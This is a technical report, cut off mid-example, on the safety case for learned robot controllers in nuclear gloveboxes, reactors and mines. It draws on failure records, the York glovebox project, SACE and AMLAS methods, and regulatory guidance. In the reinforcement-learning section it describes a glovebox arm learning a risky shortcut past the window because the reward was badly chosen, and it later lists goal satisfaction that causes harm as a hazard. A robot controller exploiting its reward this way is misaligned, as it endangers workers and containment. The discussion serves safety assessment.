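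A failure often becomes visible at a later stage than the one where it began. When Chen and colleagues gave AI models only a summary of each attempt to hang a wrench, the models kept rewriting the final reach, and the revised programs succeeded 7% of the time. The actual error came earlier, in locating the wrench's ring. Reports on every step revealed this error, and the success rate rose to 90%. Accident investigators face the same difficulty when the only record is a robot's last position and a dead video feed.

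The largest record comes from Sentry, an underwater research robot that works mostly on its own. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports of 445 dives and classified each failure by its cause, the conditions in which it occurred and its effect on the mission. Of these dives, 192 (43%) departed from the plan, but only 24 (5.4%) ended early, or about one every 225 hours over roughly 5,400 hours. This rate would not apply to a robot in a reactor, because Sentry's crew prepares it for each dive and it has no rubble to cross.

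Two language models did most of the sorting from written dive reports. They agreed on 68% of the classifications, and the researchers settled the rest by hand, so the boundaries between categories are approximate.

Operators can sometimes work around a hardware fault by changing how they run the robot. On one dive, a methane sensor fixed to the outside of Sentry created uneven drag, which made the robot wander off course above 0.6 metres a second. The crew dealt with this on later dives by limiting the speed. Similarly, some of the "no" entries in the table could become "partly" if the aim were to save the robot or finish part of the mission, rather than to prevent the original fault.

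Hardware was the most common cause of failure on Sentry, but no single cause accounted for most failures, and software errors made up a substantial share. The nuclear and mining table has no software errors. This may be because people drove those robots, so software had less to do, or because press accounts rarely go into such detail. Handing more decisions to software could therefore prevent some snags and operator slips while adding a kind of failure that the historical record barely covers.

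## When a learned controller might be safer

A learned controller is worth using in a reactor or a mine only if it prevents more harm than it adds, and does so better than a simpler tool such as a cable winder or a crowbar. Supporters call learned controllers adaptive, by which they mean four separate things. They say these controllers keep more people out of danger, recover from slips and bumps, handle objects that nobody listed in advance, and keep working after the robot is damaged or loses its communication link. The evidence for these claims varies widely, and some of it supports better engineering in general rather than learning.

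### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that takes in sensor readings and puts out movements. Training usually starts with a policy that moves a simulated robot more or less at random. A computer scores each attempt and adjusts the policy's numbers so that movements that led to high scores become more likely, then repeats this, often millions of times. The aim is to maximise

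J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E means the average over many attempts, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers choose the reward, and a poor choice can make a robot dangerous. Suppose a glovebox arm loses 1 point for every second it takes and 50 points for hitting the window. A shortcut close to the window saves 2 seconds but has a 1% chance of a collision. The arm saves 2 points and loses an average of 0.5 by taking the shortcut, so it will learn to take it. The longer route would score better only if the penalty exceeded 200 points.

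A learned policy can be small. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram four-legged robot whose neural network has two layers of 128 units and outputs eight numbers that adjust its joint positions. Engineers can also include radiation in the training reward. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) presents a training task in a simulated nuclear plant, where a robot must reach a goal without hitting the walls or going near a radiation source.

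No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated conditions during training, a method called domain randomisation. In one attempt, the floor may be as slippery as wet tile and the robot 2 kg heavier than designed. In the next, the floor may grip well but the joint sensors may be noisy. The policy has to learn movements that work across the whole range, or infer the conditions from recent sensor readings. Training this way tends to make a robot cautious, because a policy that must cope with slippery floors also moves carefully on floors with good grip.

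The conditions a controller is trained on affect how well a robot walks on a moving surface. In *Bridge the Gap* (2025), researchers tested four-legged robots on a real bridge that they could make oscillate. Robots trained partly on moving ground walked mostly straight across, while those trained only on rigid ground drifted to one side and pushed harder with their feet.

An engineer writing a conventional program has to foresee that the floor might move and write the robot's response. With domain randomisation, the engineer doesn't have to write the response, but the word "adaptive" overstates this advantage because the engineer still has to foresee the movement.

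### Copying an operator

Imitation learning uses the skill of people who already drive robot arms every day at nuclear sites. *Teaching Robots to Handle Nuclear Waste* (2025), from a project with the US Argonne National Laboratory, tested this on a stand-in task, pushing a power plug into a socket. An operator with a virtual-reality headset and a glove that measured finger movement did the task once through a remote robot, feeling the forces on its gripper. The software recorded those forces and the gripper's path.

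It then fitted the path to a model called a dynamic movement primitive, which in simplified form is

ÿ = K(g − y) − Dẏ + f

Here y is the gripper's position, ẏ its velocity and ÿ its acceleration. The first term pulls the gripper towards the goal g like a spring of stiffness K, and the second damps the motion. The last term, f, adds a push that reproduces the shape of the operator's movement and fades out near the end. Because g is set separately, the robot can make the same kind of movement towards a socket in a different place. A second statistical model reproduced the forces.

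After one demonstration, the robot succeeded from nine of ten starting positions. From the tenth, the plug hit the power strip on the way in because the software had no way to keep a held object clear of obstacles. The researchers call that starting position extreme and unlikely in practice. In a glovebox, though, an arm may start from an unusual position because the previous step went wrong.

A more general weakness of imitation is that skilled operators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A slightly wrong movement can take the robot into a situation that no recording covers, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

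### Models that take pictures and instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the bracket in the left tray", into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on a vast amount of text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind in November. With such a model, an operator at a nuclear site could describe a new job instead of waiting for an engineer to program it.

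General models still need preparation for a particular robot and room. *Nautilus* (2026) reports that a publicly released model, π0.5, could not complete a simple pick-and-place task on the study's robot without fine-tuning, or further training on examples from the new set-up. For a sealed cell, those examples would have to come from a replica or from remote operation inside the cell.

### Fixed after training, or still learning

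Engineers usually freeze a learned controller's parameters before deploying the robot. The controller can still respond if a foot slips, because its movements depend on current sensor readings. But the rule that turns readings into movements stays the same, so engineers can test the exact version that will go into the reactor.

A controller that keeps learning during use might gradually adjust to a worn gearbox that a fixed controller handles badly. However, because learning changes its control rule, the controller in use would no longer be the version that passed its tests. Learning by trial and error also involves mistakes, and even a few could break a glovebox window.

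Continuous learning on a physical robot is possible. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick, using a camera to see the screen. The robot ran learning experiments non-stop for weeks without a mechanical failure. The paper also reports that even small differences between the conditions in which a policy was learned and those in which it was used could make it perform much worse. This favours continued learning, since a frozen policy cannot correct for such differences. But mistakes in a video game are harmless, and the experiment does not show how to make the learning itself safe. A buyer who hears that a robot "adapts" should find out whether its controller still learns during use.

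### Fewer people exposed

In the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025), Richard Hawkins, who leads the university's glovebox project, says the main reason for using AI is that reinforcement learning could make the work safer by physically separating people from radioactive material. Doing the work by hand also creates waste. In Robohub's *Dr Rustam Stolkin and robots that learn* (2017), Stolkin, a nuclear roboticist at the University of Birmingham, says that for each container of original waste, workers fill more than ten others with contaminated suits, gloves and respirators.

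A remotely operated robot keeps people away from the hazard just as a learned one does, but a learned controller could add working hours. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained glovebox operators are in short supply, which creates a backlog and adds to fatigue. If the shortage means that people go on working through gloves, or that waste stays longer in ageing cabinets, a robot that needs no operator could reduce exposure indirectly. A site can check whether this applies by counting the hours its remote arms stand idle because no operator is free.

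The robot must also not need too many repairs. Suppose a robot replaces manual work that requires 20 entries into a contaminated area each year, but each breakdown takes four entries to fix. Five breakdowns a year would cancel the benefit. The field robots in Section 3 averaged at best 24 hours between failures, so they would have had five breakdowns after about 120 hours of work.

Better preparation can reduce how often staff enter a hazardous area, even without a learned controller. Nuclear Engineering International's *Simulators and waste handling* explains that every entry to adjust the programmed robot at one Sellafield waste facility risks exposing staff to radiation and damaging the equipment. A simulator lets engineers test a new program first and then send it to the robot digitally.

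### Recovering from slips and unexpected contact

Recovering from errors can make a robot much more reliable, even if it makes as many errors as before. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified calculation. If the first attempt at a task fails 5% of the time, and attempts to recover also fail 5% of the time, only 0.25% of tasks end in failure.

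Their calculation assumes that the person or robot doing the task notices every error. More generally,

final failure rate = p(1 − dr)

where p is the chance of an error, d the chance of detecting it and r the chance of recovering once it has been detected. If the robot detects only 80% of its errors, the rate rises from 0.25% to 1.2%. Making recovery perfect would then reduce it only to 1%, while raising detection to 95% would bring it down to about 0.5%. In this case, money spent on better sensors does more good than a cleverer recovery.

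A robot also can't try again after some errors. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin point out that a bad grip on a sharp object would only scratch most robot arms, but in a glovebox it could tear the arm's protective sleeve or breach the containment.

Walking robots provide the best evidence that learning helps with slips. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee et al., 2020) trained a controller on rigid simulated ground, and the real robot then walked through mud and snow without using cameras. Two years later, Miki and colleagues added sensors that measure the terrain ahead, and their robot completed an Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people. Engineers had struggled for decades to program such behaviour by hand. However, it is hard to predict what a policy will tolerate, since training on rigid ground was enough for mud but not for the oscillating bridge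 in the later experiment.

More recent trials show how much two learned controllers can differ. *LoComposition* (2026) moved two policies straight from simulation to a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Only one of them was trained with a reward that penalized energy use. The researchers ran each course five times and counted any human intervention as a failure.

| Course | Without energy penalty | With energy penalty |
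|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 12% ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm platforms, then a 25% ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A demonstration on a flat floor would have made the two controllers look equally reliable. Five runs are too few to measure either success rate precisely, but the gap on the hardest course is large.

Recovery from a fall is another candidate for learning. In a conventional design, software has to recognise the fall and switch to a separate recovery routine, and it can switch at the wrong moment. The robot in *Around the World* avoids that switch by using one network for flight, landing and walking. But it weighs 270 grams, so it lands from a 30 cm drop with about 0.8 joules of energy, compared with about 180 joules for a 60 kg inspection robot. The heavier robot can recover only if its legs and sensors still work after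 the impact.

It is harder to judge from this evidence how safely a learned controller would handle an arm's contact with objects. A walking robot touches the ground at every step, so its training includes many contacts, and a misplaced foot usually does little harm, whereas an arm may touch a fragile container only once.

### Handling waste no one has catalogued

Part of the case for learning is that engineers cannot program a grasp in advance for each object when they don't know what the objects will be. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin describe a common glovebox job in which an operator empties a sealed canister, inspects the contents and sorts them by how they must be disposed of. Until the canister is open, nobody knows exactly what is in it or how contaminated it is. The University of Birmingham describes a similar problem on a larger scale at Sellafield, which planned to cut open decades-old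 waste containers, often with unknown contents, and repack them.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) states the general principle that reinforcement learning suits tasks for which engineers have no good model or find one hard to write down. A heap of bent pipe and old gloves is probably hard to model, unlike a gearbox.

In the 2017 interview, Stolkin said that a robot which has learned to grasp one object can adapt that grasp to another shape, and that the Birmingham laboratory's robots had grasped objects resembling nuclear waste without human help. Stolkin also warned that nobody knew how to produce enough training data for complex real environments. Large general models have since partly solved this problem, because they are trained on data about many objects collected elsewhere. The failure in *Nautilus* shows that what a model learns from such data does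 not automatically transfer to a new robot.

Unfamiliar objects also create a risk specific to learned controllers. A program that checks objects against a list can stop and call an operator when nothing matches. A neural network will generally produce an answer even for an object unlike all its training examples, unless engineers add a way to recognise unfamiliar objects. If the network mistakes a sealed battery for a piece of pipe, the robot may cut the battery. A site could get much of the benefit at lower risk by using a learned model to suggest what an object is and where to grip it, while a person approves the suggestion and ordinary software moves the arm.

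### Carrying on after damage or a lost link

The risk of losing the link is a good reason to let a robot make some decisions itself, but it need not learn how to make them. In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines*, Gao and Awuah-Offei (2026) sent a Boston Dynamics Spot through an experimental mine in Missouri with no network and almost no light. It reached its target in all 20 runs, covering 717 metres in about 29 minutes of travel, and nobody had to intervene.

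The navigation system had no learned components. A laser scanner and a motion sensor tracked Spot's position, and software matched each scan to a stored map. Other software sorted the scanned points into ground and obstacles, found the shortest route and steered the robot along it at up to half a metre a second. If a rock had fallen since the mapping, the system could add it to the map and plan around it. Spot's own software still placed the feet, and it may include the neural network described in Section 1, so learning may have helped the robot walk.

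The test was easier than a rescue because someone had first driven the robot through the mine to make the map, and the passages were 2 to 4 metres wide with little change in height. After an explosion, an old map could be badly wrong. Teams in DARPA's earlier underground contest had to explore places they had never seen, and several used learned software to recognise objects or judge whether ground was passable.

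That software needed more power. Gao and Awuah-Offei's computer had a limit of 40 watts, while one contest team reported peaks of 425 watts. By the figures in Section 3, a whole ANYmal X uses between 470 and 930 watts on average. In a sealed housing that cannot use a cooling fan, a few hundred extra watts of heat could rule out even a learned system that navigates well.

*Robots That Can Adapt like Animals* (Cully et al., 2015) describes the classic experiment on damage. The researchers used simulation to build a catalogue of thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged a leg, the robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked by trying promising entries from the catalogue. This falls between frozen and continuous learning, because the robot experiments during use, but only with movements prepared beforehand. It would suit a robot limping out of a wide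 corridor better than an arm beside a glass window.

This method would not help with many of the faults in Sections 2 and 3, because choosing a different gait cannot restore a dark camera or a flat battery. *Deployment Is Not Destiny* (2026) describes a more recent trial in which a person adapted the robot. The trial simulated a partial blackout at a working reactor, with real radioactive material hidden from view. Spot followed a human teammate through the building and searched for the source. To cope with the dark, the teammate replaced the robot's camera with a thermal one and added the software to use it. This is a practical way to adapt a robot when someone can stand next to it.

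### The York glovebox project

York's AID project ("Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning") comes closest to using reinforcement learning in a nuclear job. It began in 2024 with funding from RAICo, a joint robotics and AI programme run by Sellafield Ltd, the University of Manchester, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

The robot is a UR16e, an ordinary industrial arm, with a two-fingered gripper. Two cameras, one on each side of the work area, measure depth. Imrie and Stefanakos write that the team chose the equipment to approximate the set-up at RAICo's laboratory, then copied it in a simulator called Gazebo. The team trained the policy in the simulator because reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a real arm could conveniently provide. The policy only has to identify objects of different types, pick them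 up and move them.

The team showed the mock glovebox and its simulation to regulators and companies at a RAICo event in January 2025, and gave live demonstrations later that year. They mainly studied how to make a safety argument for such an arm, including an analysis of its hazards. The project shows that engineers can build and train an arm of this kind, but the team's accounts report no success rate, so it doesn't show that the arm is safer than an operator.

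The team assumed that the objects were already untangled when the arm touched them, which removes one of the hardest parts of sorting real waste. But they also assumed that no person would correct the arm, which makes the job harder than it would be at a site with an operator on watch.

Mulvana and colleagues, including Hawkins and Matt Osborne of York and engineers from RAICo and the company AtkinsRéalis, asked whether AI would solve the glovebox's problems or add new ones. They considered adding AI to a real glovebox with two robot arms, where it would identify a radioactive sample and then guide it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. The benefits they list include less radiation exposure and continuous work without operator fatigue.

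They also list hazards whose causes do not exist in conventional systems. The AI might mistake one object for another and take an unsafe action, or fail to recognise that the system is in an unsafe state. It might interact with its surroundings in unintended ways, or satisfy its goal in a way that causes harm, as with the shortcut past the window in the earlier example. They judge that the AI in this design could not cause harm directly, but could contribute to it in ways that the software it replaced could not.

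A glovebox is still a sensible place to start. Mulvana and colleagues note that engineers can control its lighting, pressure and humidity, which leaves fewer conditions to foresee than in a mine or a wrecked reactor. They also admit that the objects in their imagined system had unusually well-controlled shapes and sizes.

### What the most capable robots can do now

General robot models have improved quickly. DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives results for some of them.

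| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

The best-known result for Gemini Robotics 2.5 comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted.

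This is a strong result for a humanoid in a working factory, but it is weak evidence about waste handling. The brackets were known parts in a lit, clean building, where someone could pick up a dropped one. At 96% per task, a robot would complete ten tasks in a row about 66% of the time if failures were independent. The figure also doesn't reflect how serious the failures were, since putting a bracket in the wrong slot and smashing a window each count as one failure. Sweeping may be a closer match to handling loose debris, and the model failed at it nearly half the time.

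General language models can also direct robots. Anthropic found in its robot experiments that these models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. A success rate from a test of such a pair measures the model and controller together, so a buyer who changed either one would need new tests.

These results may soon be out of date. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how the roboticist Benjie Holson set household challenges believing that home robots were 15 years away, and how robots were folding laundry within months. However fast robots improve, though, someone still has to test them in contaminated or gassy places to get the missing evidence.

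### Rival ways to get the same benefit

Remote operation can still be improved considerably. The University of Birmingham describes a nuclear operator who moved each joint of an arm with its own switch, guessing from experience where the gripper would end up. It calls such methods standard in the industry. Software that lets the operator steer the gripper directly would remove that guesswork, using mathematics that is decades old and needs no training data.

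Remote arms also have the better record in real gloveboxes. *RrOBO*, a 2025 account on the British government's website, reports that the Sellafield arm described in Section 1 carried out a series of precise tasks without breaching containment, and that the project finished months early. The York arm has worked only in a mock-up. Nobody has given both arms the same job, so this does not prove that remote operation is safer, but a site that needs to empty a glovebox next year has much more evidence to rely on if it chooses the remote arm.

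A person and a learned controller can also share the work. Stolkin described a French system in which an operator moved the gripper towards an object while AI turned the gripper to the correct angle. The AI also moved a camera on a second arm to keep the best view. This could help with the narrow camera views and fatigue described in Section 4, and the operator would still decide when to touch anything.

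Simpler tools can make the task easier. Tipping a canister into a shallow tray with dividers would separate many objects before an arm had to grasp them. A magnet could lift steel scraps regardless of their shape, and a wider gripper tolerates larger position errors, as calculated in Section 4. These changes would also help a learned controller, so a site loses little by trying them first.

The most useful experiment would compare a learned controller with the best conventional alternative on the same robot and the same job, but none of the trials in this section did that. *LoComposition* compared two learned policies, Gao and Awuah-Offei tested only a conventional system, and the plug experiment did not compare methods. On this evidence, the case for learning is strongest for walking over rough ground and grasping unfamiliar objects, and weakest for following a mapped route, where conventional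 software already works well.

### Japan's plan for Fukushima

Japan may provide the first large test. *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026), a Nikkei report, covers the planned consortium mentioned in Section 1. According to Kim, AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities are expected to join, and the economy ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. The plan concerns what its backers call "physical AI", which controls a robot's movements without a person steering.

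The robots would mostly prepare for the removal of melted fuel by surveying the buildings and clearing obstructions, often where radiation is too high for people. This work has to be done before crews can install the removal equipment. The candidates include robots for collecting data, as well as the drones and pipe-cutting arms mentioned in Section 1.

These jobs need different amounts of learning. A drone that surveys the same rooms repeatedly could follow a map, much as Spot did in the Missouri mine. Cutting a pipe is harder to program, because a corroded pipe may spring or drop when the blade goes through, and the robot cannot undo the cut.

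The 2037 date for large-scale fuel removal leaves about ten years for trials. Engineers could use the three-dimensional data from the arm now in Unit 2 to build a replica of the vessel, train a learned controller in it, and test a conventional controller in the same replica.

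## Deciding what must be shown before a learned controller is used

Before a learned controller can do safety-related work at a British nuclear site, the site's operator needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a specific job in a specific place. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can examine and challenge it. To build the argument, engineers define the operating conditions, look for hazards, turn the hazards into requirements, and then gather evidence that the controller meets them. An early mistake carries through the later steps, because engineers won't test for a hazard they didn't identify.

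The two glovebox projects in Section 5 (York's trained arm and the paper study by Mulvana and colleagues) have published parts of such an argument, but neither has published a complete safety case.

Both projects drew on methods from the University of York. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine, including its arms, cameras and cabinet. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers only the learned component and fits inside SACE.

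### Defining the operating conditions

SACE begins with descriptions of where the system will work, which decisions it may make itself, and the situations in which it will make them. Mulvana and colleagues found that a small change to one description often forced them to rewrite the others. If the arm may choose its own cutting tool, for example, the engineers have to list the tools and consider what happens when it picks the wrong one. The team logged every change and the reason for it, and later used the log as evidence.

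The full description of the glovebox soon grew too large for the project, so the team narrowed it to four tasks: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and recognising an object. They excluded passing items out of the glovebox, which they knew was hazardous but did not think was feasible with current technology. Some tasks therefore have no hazard analysis, and a safety case built on this work could not cover them.

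Describing the operating conditions also revealed failures in the system outside the AI that had not come up in earlier discussions, and the team recommends the exercise even to organisations with no plans for autonomy.

### Asking "what if"

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured way of asking what could go wrong. Chemical engineers developed it for process plants. People from several disciplines go through a design one step at a time and apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than" to each step. For each deviation the guide words suggest, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it.

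Imrie and Stefanakos report that the York team used SHARD, a hazard analysis method for computer-controlled systems, and a functional failure analysis, which examines what happens if each function fails in each operating mode. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that SHARD covers the whole computer-based system, not only its software, and that engineers should use it during design rather than as an audit afterwards.

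SHARD's usual guide words are omission, commission, early, late and wrong value. The table applies them to releasing a can above a tray, one step of a glovebox job. Its entries are illustrations, not the York team's findings.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The gripper stays closed | The arm carries the can back across the cabinet |
| Commission | The gripper opens when it should stay closed | The can falls during the move and bursts |
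| Early | The gripper opens before it reaches the tray | The can hits the edge and rolls under the arm |
| Late | The gripper opens after the arm has started to rise | The can drops from a height |
| Wrong value | The gripper opens only partway | The can catches on one finger and the arm drags it |

The guide words are only prompts, and the result depends on how imaginatively the analysts use them. They are harder to apply to a learned controller. An engineer can point to the line in a conventional program that opens the gripper, but a neural network may output a stream of joint movements, none of them labelled "release the can". The analysts then have to apply the guide words to the arm's behaviour instead of its code.

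SACE adds an analysis of decisions. At each decision point, the team lists what the system could do, then compares the real situation with the system's estimate of it. If the system misidentifies a sealed battery as pipe, the mistake described in Section 5, cutting the battery could start a fire. Misidentifying a pipe as a battery only causes the arm to set aside something it could have cut.

This produced so many combinations that Mulvana and colleagues rated each outcome by severity and concentrated on those that could injure someone. The possible injuries were cuts, indirect exposure to radiation and, if the system failed completely, direct exposure. SACE gave them no method for checking that they had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. Their list therefore contains the hazards that a group of experts thought of, and an assessor should ask who was in the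 group, which ought to include someone who has worked in a glovebox.

### From hazards to requirements

The York team derived top-level safety requirements from its analysis. The arm must classify objects correctly and put them in the right place, handle them safely, complete its tasks reliably, and keep the glovebox and the layout inside it intact. The team linked each requirement to the severity of the possible consequences if the arm failed to meet it. These are sensible aims, but nobody can test them until someone decides how many misclassifications are acceptable or how hard the arm may press on the glass.

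Mulvana and colleagues published two narrower examples. In one, the arm carries an object towards the frame that supports it without changing course. The collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox, so the arm must keep a safe distance from the frame while moving. In the other, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached. This could damage the object or spread contamination inside the cabinet, so the arm must make sure it has the correct tool before grasping.

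The safe distance must still be specified as a number. Suppose the cameras can misplace the frame by up to 10 mm, the arm needs 30 mm to stop, and the object can stick out 20 mm further than the software estimates. The arm then has to stay at least 60 mm from the object's estimated surface. This figure holds only if the vision system locates the frame to within 10 mm, so that accuracy becomes a requirement on the system, including any neural network it uses to locate the frame.

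The frame in this case does not move, so it is easier for engineers to store its position and have ordinary software reject any path that comes too close. A coded connector could likewise identify the attached tool without a camera. Mulvana and colleagues found that predefined behaviour could easily replace the autonomous decision in a significant number of cases. Each replacement leaves the team with less to prove about a neural network, so it is worth looking for replacements before gathering any evidence.

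### Evidence for the learned part

AMLAS deals with whatever remains. It has six stages, and a team that fails one goes back to an earlier stage.

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned part |
| 2. Requirements | Rewrites them in terms that engineers can train for and measure |
| 3. Data | Decides what data or practice the controller needs, and justifies the choice |
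| 4. Learning | Trains the controller, records the design choices and runs its own tests |
| 5. Verification | Has a separate team test the controller |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the controller in the complete system and logs its errors |

York researchers designed AMLAS for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error and so generate their own data. Instead of a set of examples, Stage 3 produces a plan for training, a plan for the developers' tests, and a plan for the separate team's tests, which the developers do not see. The team also has to justify its simulator. For the glovebox arm, Imrie and Stefanakos say they would need evidence of how accurate the simulated physics is and how similar the simulated and real set-ups are.

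The paper applies the stages to a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones, which could represent patches of radiation. A HAZOP found that about 20 time steps in these zones could damage the goods. The team limited collisions because recovering a damaged vehicle would put people at risk.

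| | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | General verification (500 runs) | Started near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The controller passed both sets of general tests, though its success rate was so close to the limit that it could have passed by luck. When the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it failed two of the three requirements. The team also fed 5,000 simulated runs into a simplified mathematical model and used software to check the requirements. The controller passed that check too, so only the test at close range revealed the weakness. For a glovebox arm, a similar test might start with the gripper beside the window or a can already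 on its side.

The example also has a flaw that an assessor should look for in real safety cases. The requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the test result is an average of 15.9 steps, so many individual runs could have exceeded the limit.

Two of the paper's formulas are wrong as printed. One subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The other uses the code for a collision where it should use the code for arriving, so it requires collisions in at least 60% of runs. The vehicle's low collision rate suggests that the team's software was correct. Still, a similar error in the software's reward function could train a dangerous controller, so someone outside the development team should check the source code against the written requirements.

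Some faults appear only in the complete system. The vehicle might learn always to drive in reverse, and could then spill its load while meeting every requirement in the table. The log in stage 6 therefore has to record sequences of movements, since each movement may look harmless on its own. The engineers might then add a shield, which is software that replaces a dangerous command with a safe one.

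When asked about testing to destruction at an industry forum in June 2025, Imrie also said that deliberately making a system fail is invaluable, because the data help a team show that it understands how the system behaves.

### What users of SACE reported

The project by Mulvana and colleagues was about 40% complete when they described it in 2024. Most of the effort went into the first three of SACE's eight phases, which cover the operating conditions, the hazards and the rules for safe behaviour. They expected the AI safety case to need at least as much work as the conventional one, so a team new to the method should allow about twice the usual time for safety work.

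They also concluded that a team cannot apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the hazards should shape that choice. This is difficult in the nuclear industry where, they note, hardly any autonomous system is designed from scratch, and their own glovebox came with fixed hardware. A site retrofitting an old glovebox cannot redesign the cabinet, but it can do the analysis before it orders the arm, gripper and cameras.

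The project also found gaps in the rules, because British guidance on nuclear safety cases is written for sites and facilities, not small systems. The team found some conflicts with the conditions of current site licences too. Neither glovebox project tested whether following SACE or AMLAS reduces accidents. The best evidence for the methods is that they exposed particular problems, such as unnecessary autonomous decisions and a controller that performed poorly near obstacles.

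### The two-part test for software

Britain's nuclear industry justifies safety-related computer systems in two parts. **Production excellence** means showing that the developers worked to high standards at every stage, from specification to finished system. **Independent confidence-building** means having other people thoroughly assess whether the system is fit for its purpose. For a conventional program that stops an arm near a window, the developers would trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and a separate team would then analyse the code and run its own tests.

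The safety consultancy Adelard completed *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for ONR in March. The study expects AI systems to face the same test and explains why both parts are hard for them to meet.

Production excellence relies on accepted good practice, but the field is changing too fast for much of that practice to settle. Even perfect compliance would prove less for a neural network than for ordinary software. Good practice prevents design faults and removes those that occur, which requires engineers to trace a fault to its source. They usually cannot trace a bad movement to one decision in a neural network's design. The movement is also hard to correct, because retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere. An arm retrained to stay away from the window may grip cans differently, so the team has to repeat all its tests.

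Independent assessors also have fewer tools. They can prove that the program running the network will not crash, but they can assess the trained network mostly by testing it on inputs and checking the outputs. With a simple program, a tester can often assume that if two similar inputs give good results, an input between them will too. A network may handle two camera images correctly but fail on one that looks halfway between them, and there are far too many possible images to test them all.

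A controller that keeps learning during use is even harder to justify, because the safety case would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases. For now, a site that wants approval should freeze the controller before testing it.

A companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), proposes research into replacing the two-part test with more detailed arguments about a system's individual properties. A site applying today should still plan to meet the existing test.

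### Less reliable, but possibly still acceptable

Adelard concludes that, except in the simplest applications, an AI component cannot be as reliable as conventional software with current technology, whether reliability is measured as failures per year or as probability of failure on demand.

A site operator has to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Using AI may still be justified if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. For a robot that keeps workers away from radiation, the comparison has to include recovery from failures, like the repairs in Section 5. Sending someone to open a contaminated cabinet may be more dangerous than doing the whole job by hand.

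An engineer can also limit what the controller can do. If the arm's motors are too weak to crack the window, no command from the network can crack it. But as Adelard points out, a random number generator would be equally safe within such limits, so the site still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative.

Adelard's route map rates risk by how much the system may do on its own. Systems that only inform or advise are rated low, those with limited control medium, and fully autonomous ones high. It also considers whether anyone would notice a failure. A dropped can is obvious, but a battery put in the bin for metal pipe may go unnoticed until someone crushes the contents.

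The York team assumed that the autonomous system carries all responsibility for safety, which puts its arm in the highest class. The arrangement in Section 5, in which a network suggests a grip and a person approves it, would rate much lower, though advice that misleads the operator can still be dangerous. The route map recommends developing methods for systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It places the British nuclear industry early in the first of three phases, which is for identifying gaps.

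### A worked ALARP comparison

Under the ALARP test, a site must take a safety measure unless its cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The site therefore has to compare the learned controller with every other reasonable option, not only with the way people do the job now.

The figures in this example are invented. They use the person-millisievert, which adds up the doses of everyone involved.

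- Working by hand gives a glovebox team 8 person-millisieverts a year. Gloves get pierced now and then, which adds 1 a year on average.
- If a robot arm does all the work, the people who repair it receive 2 a year.
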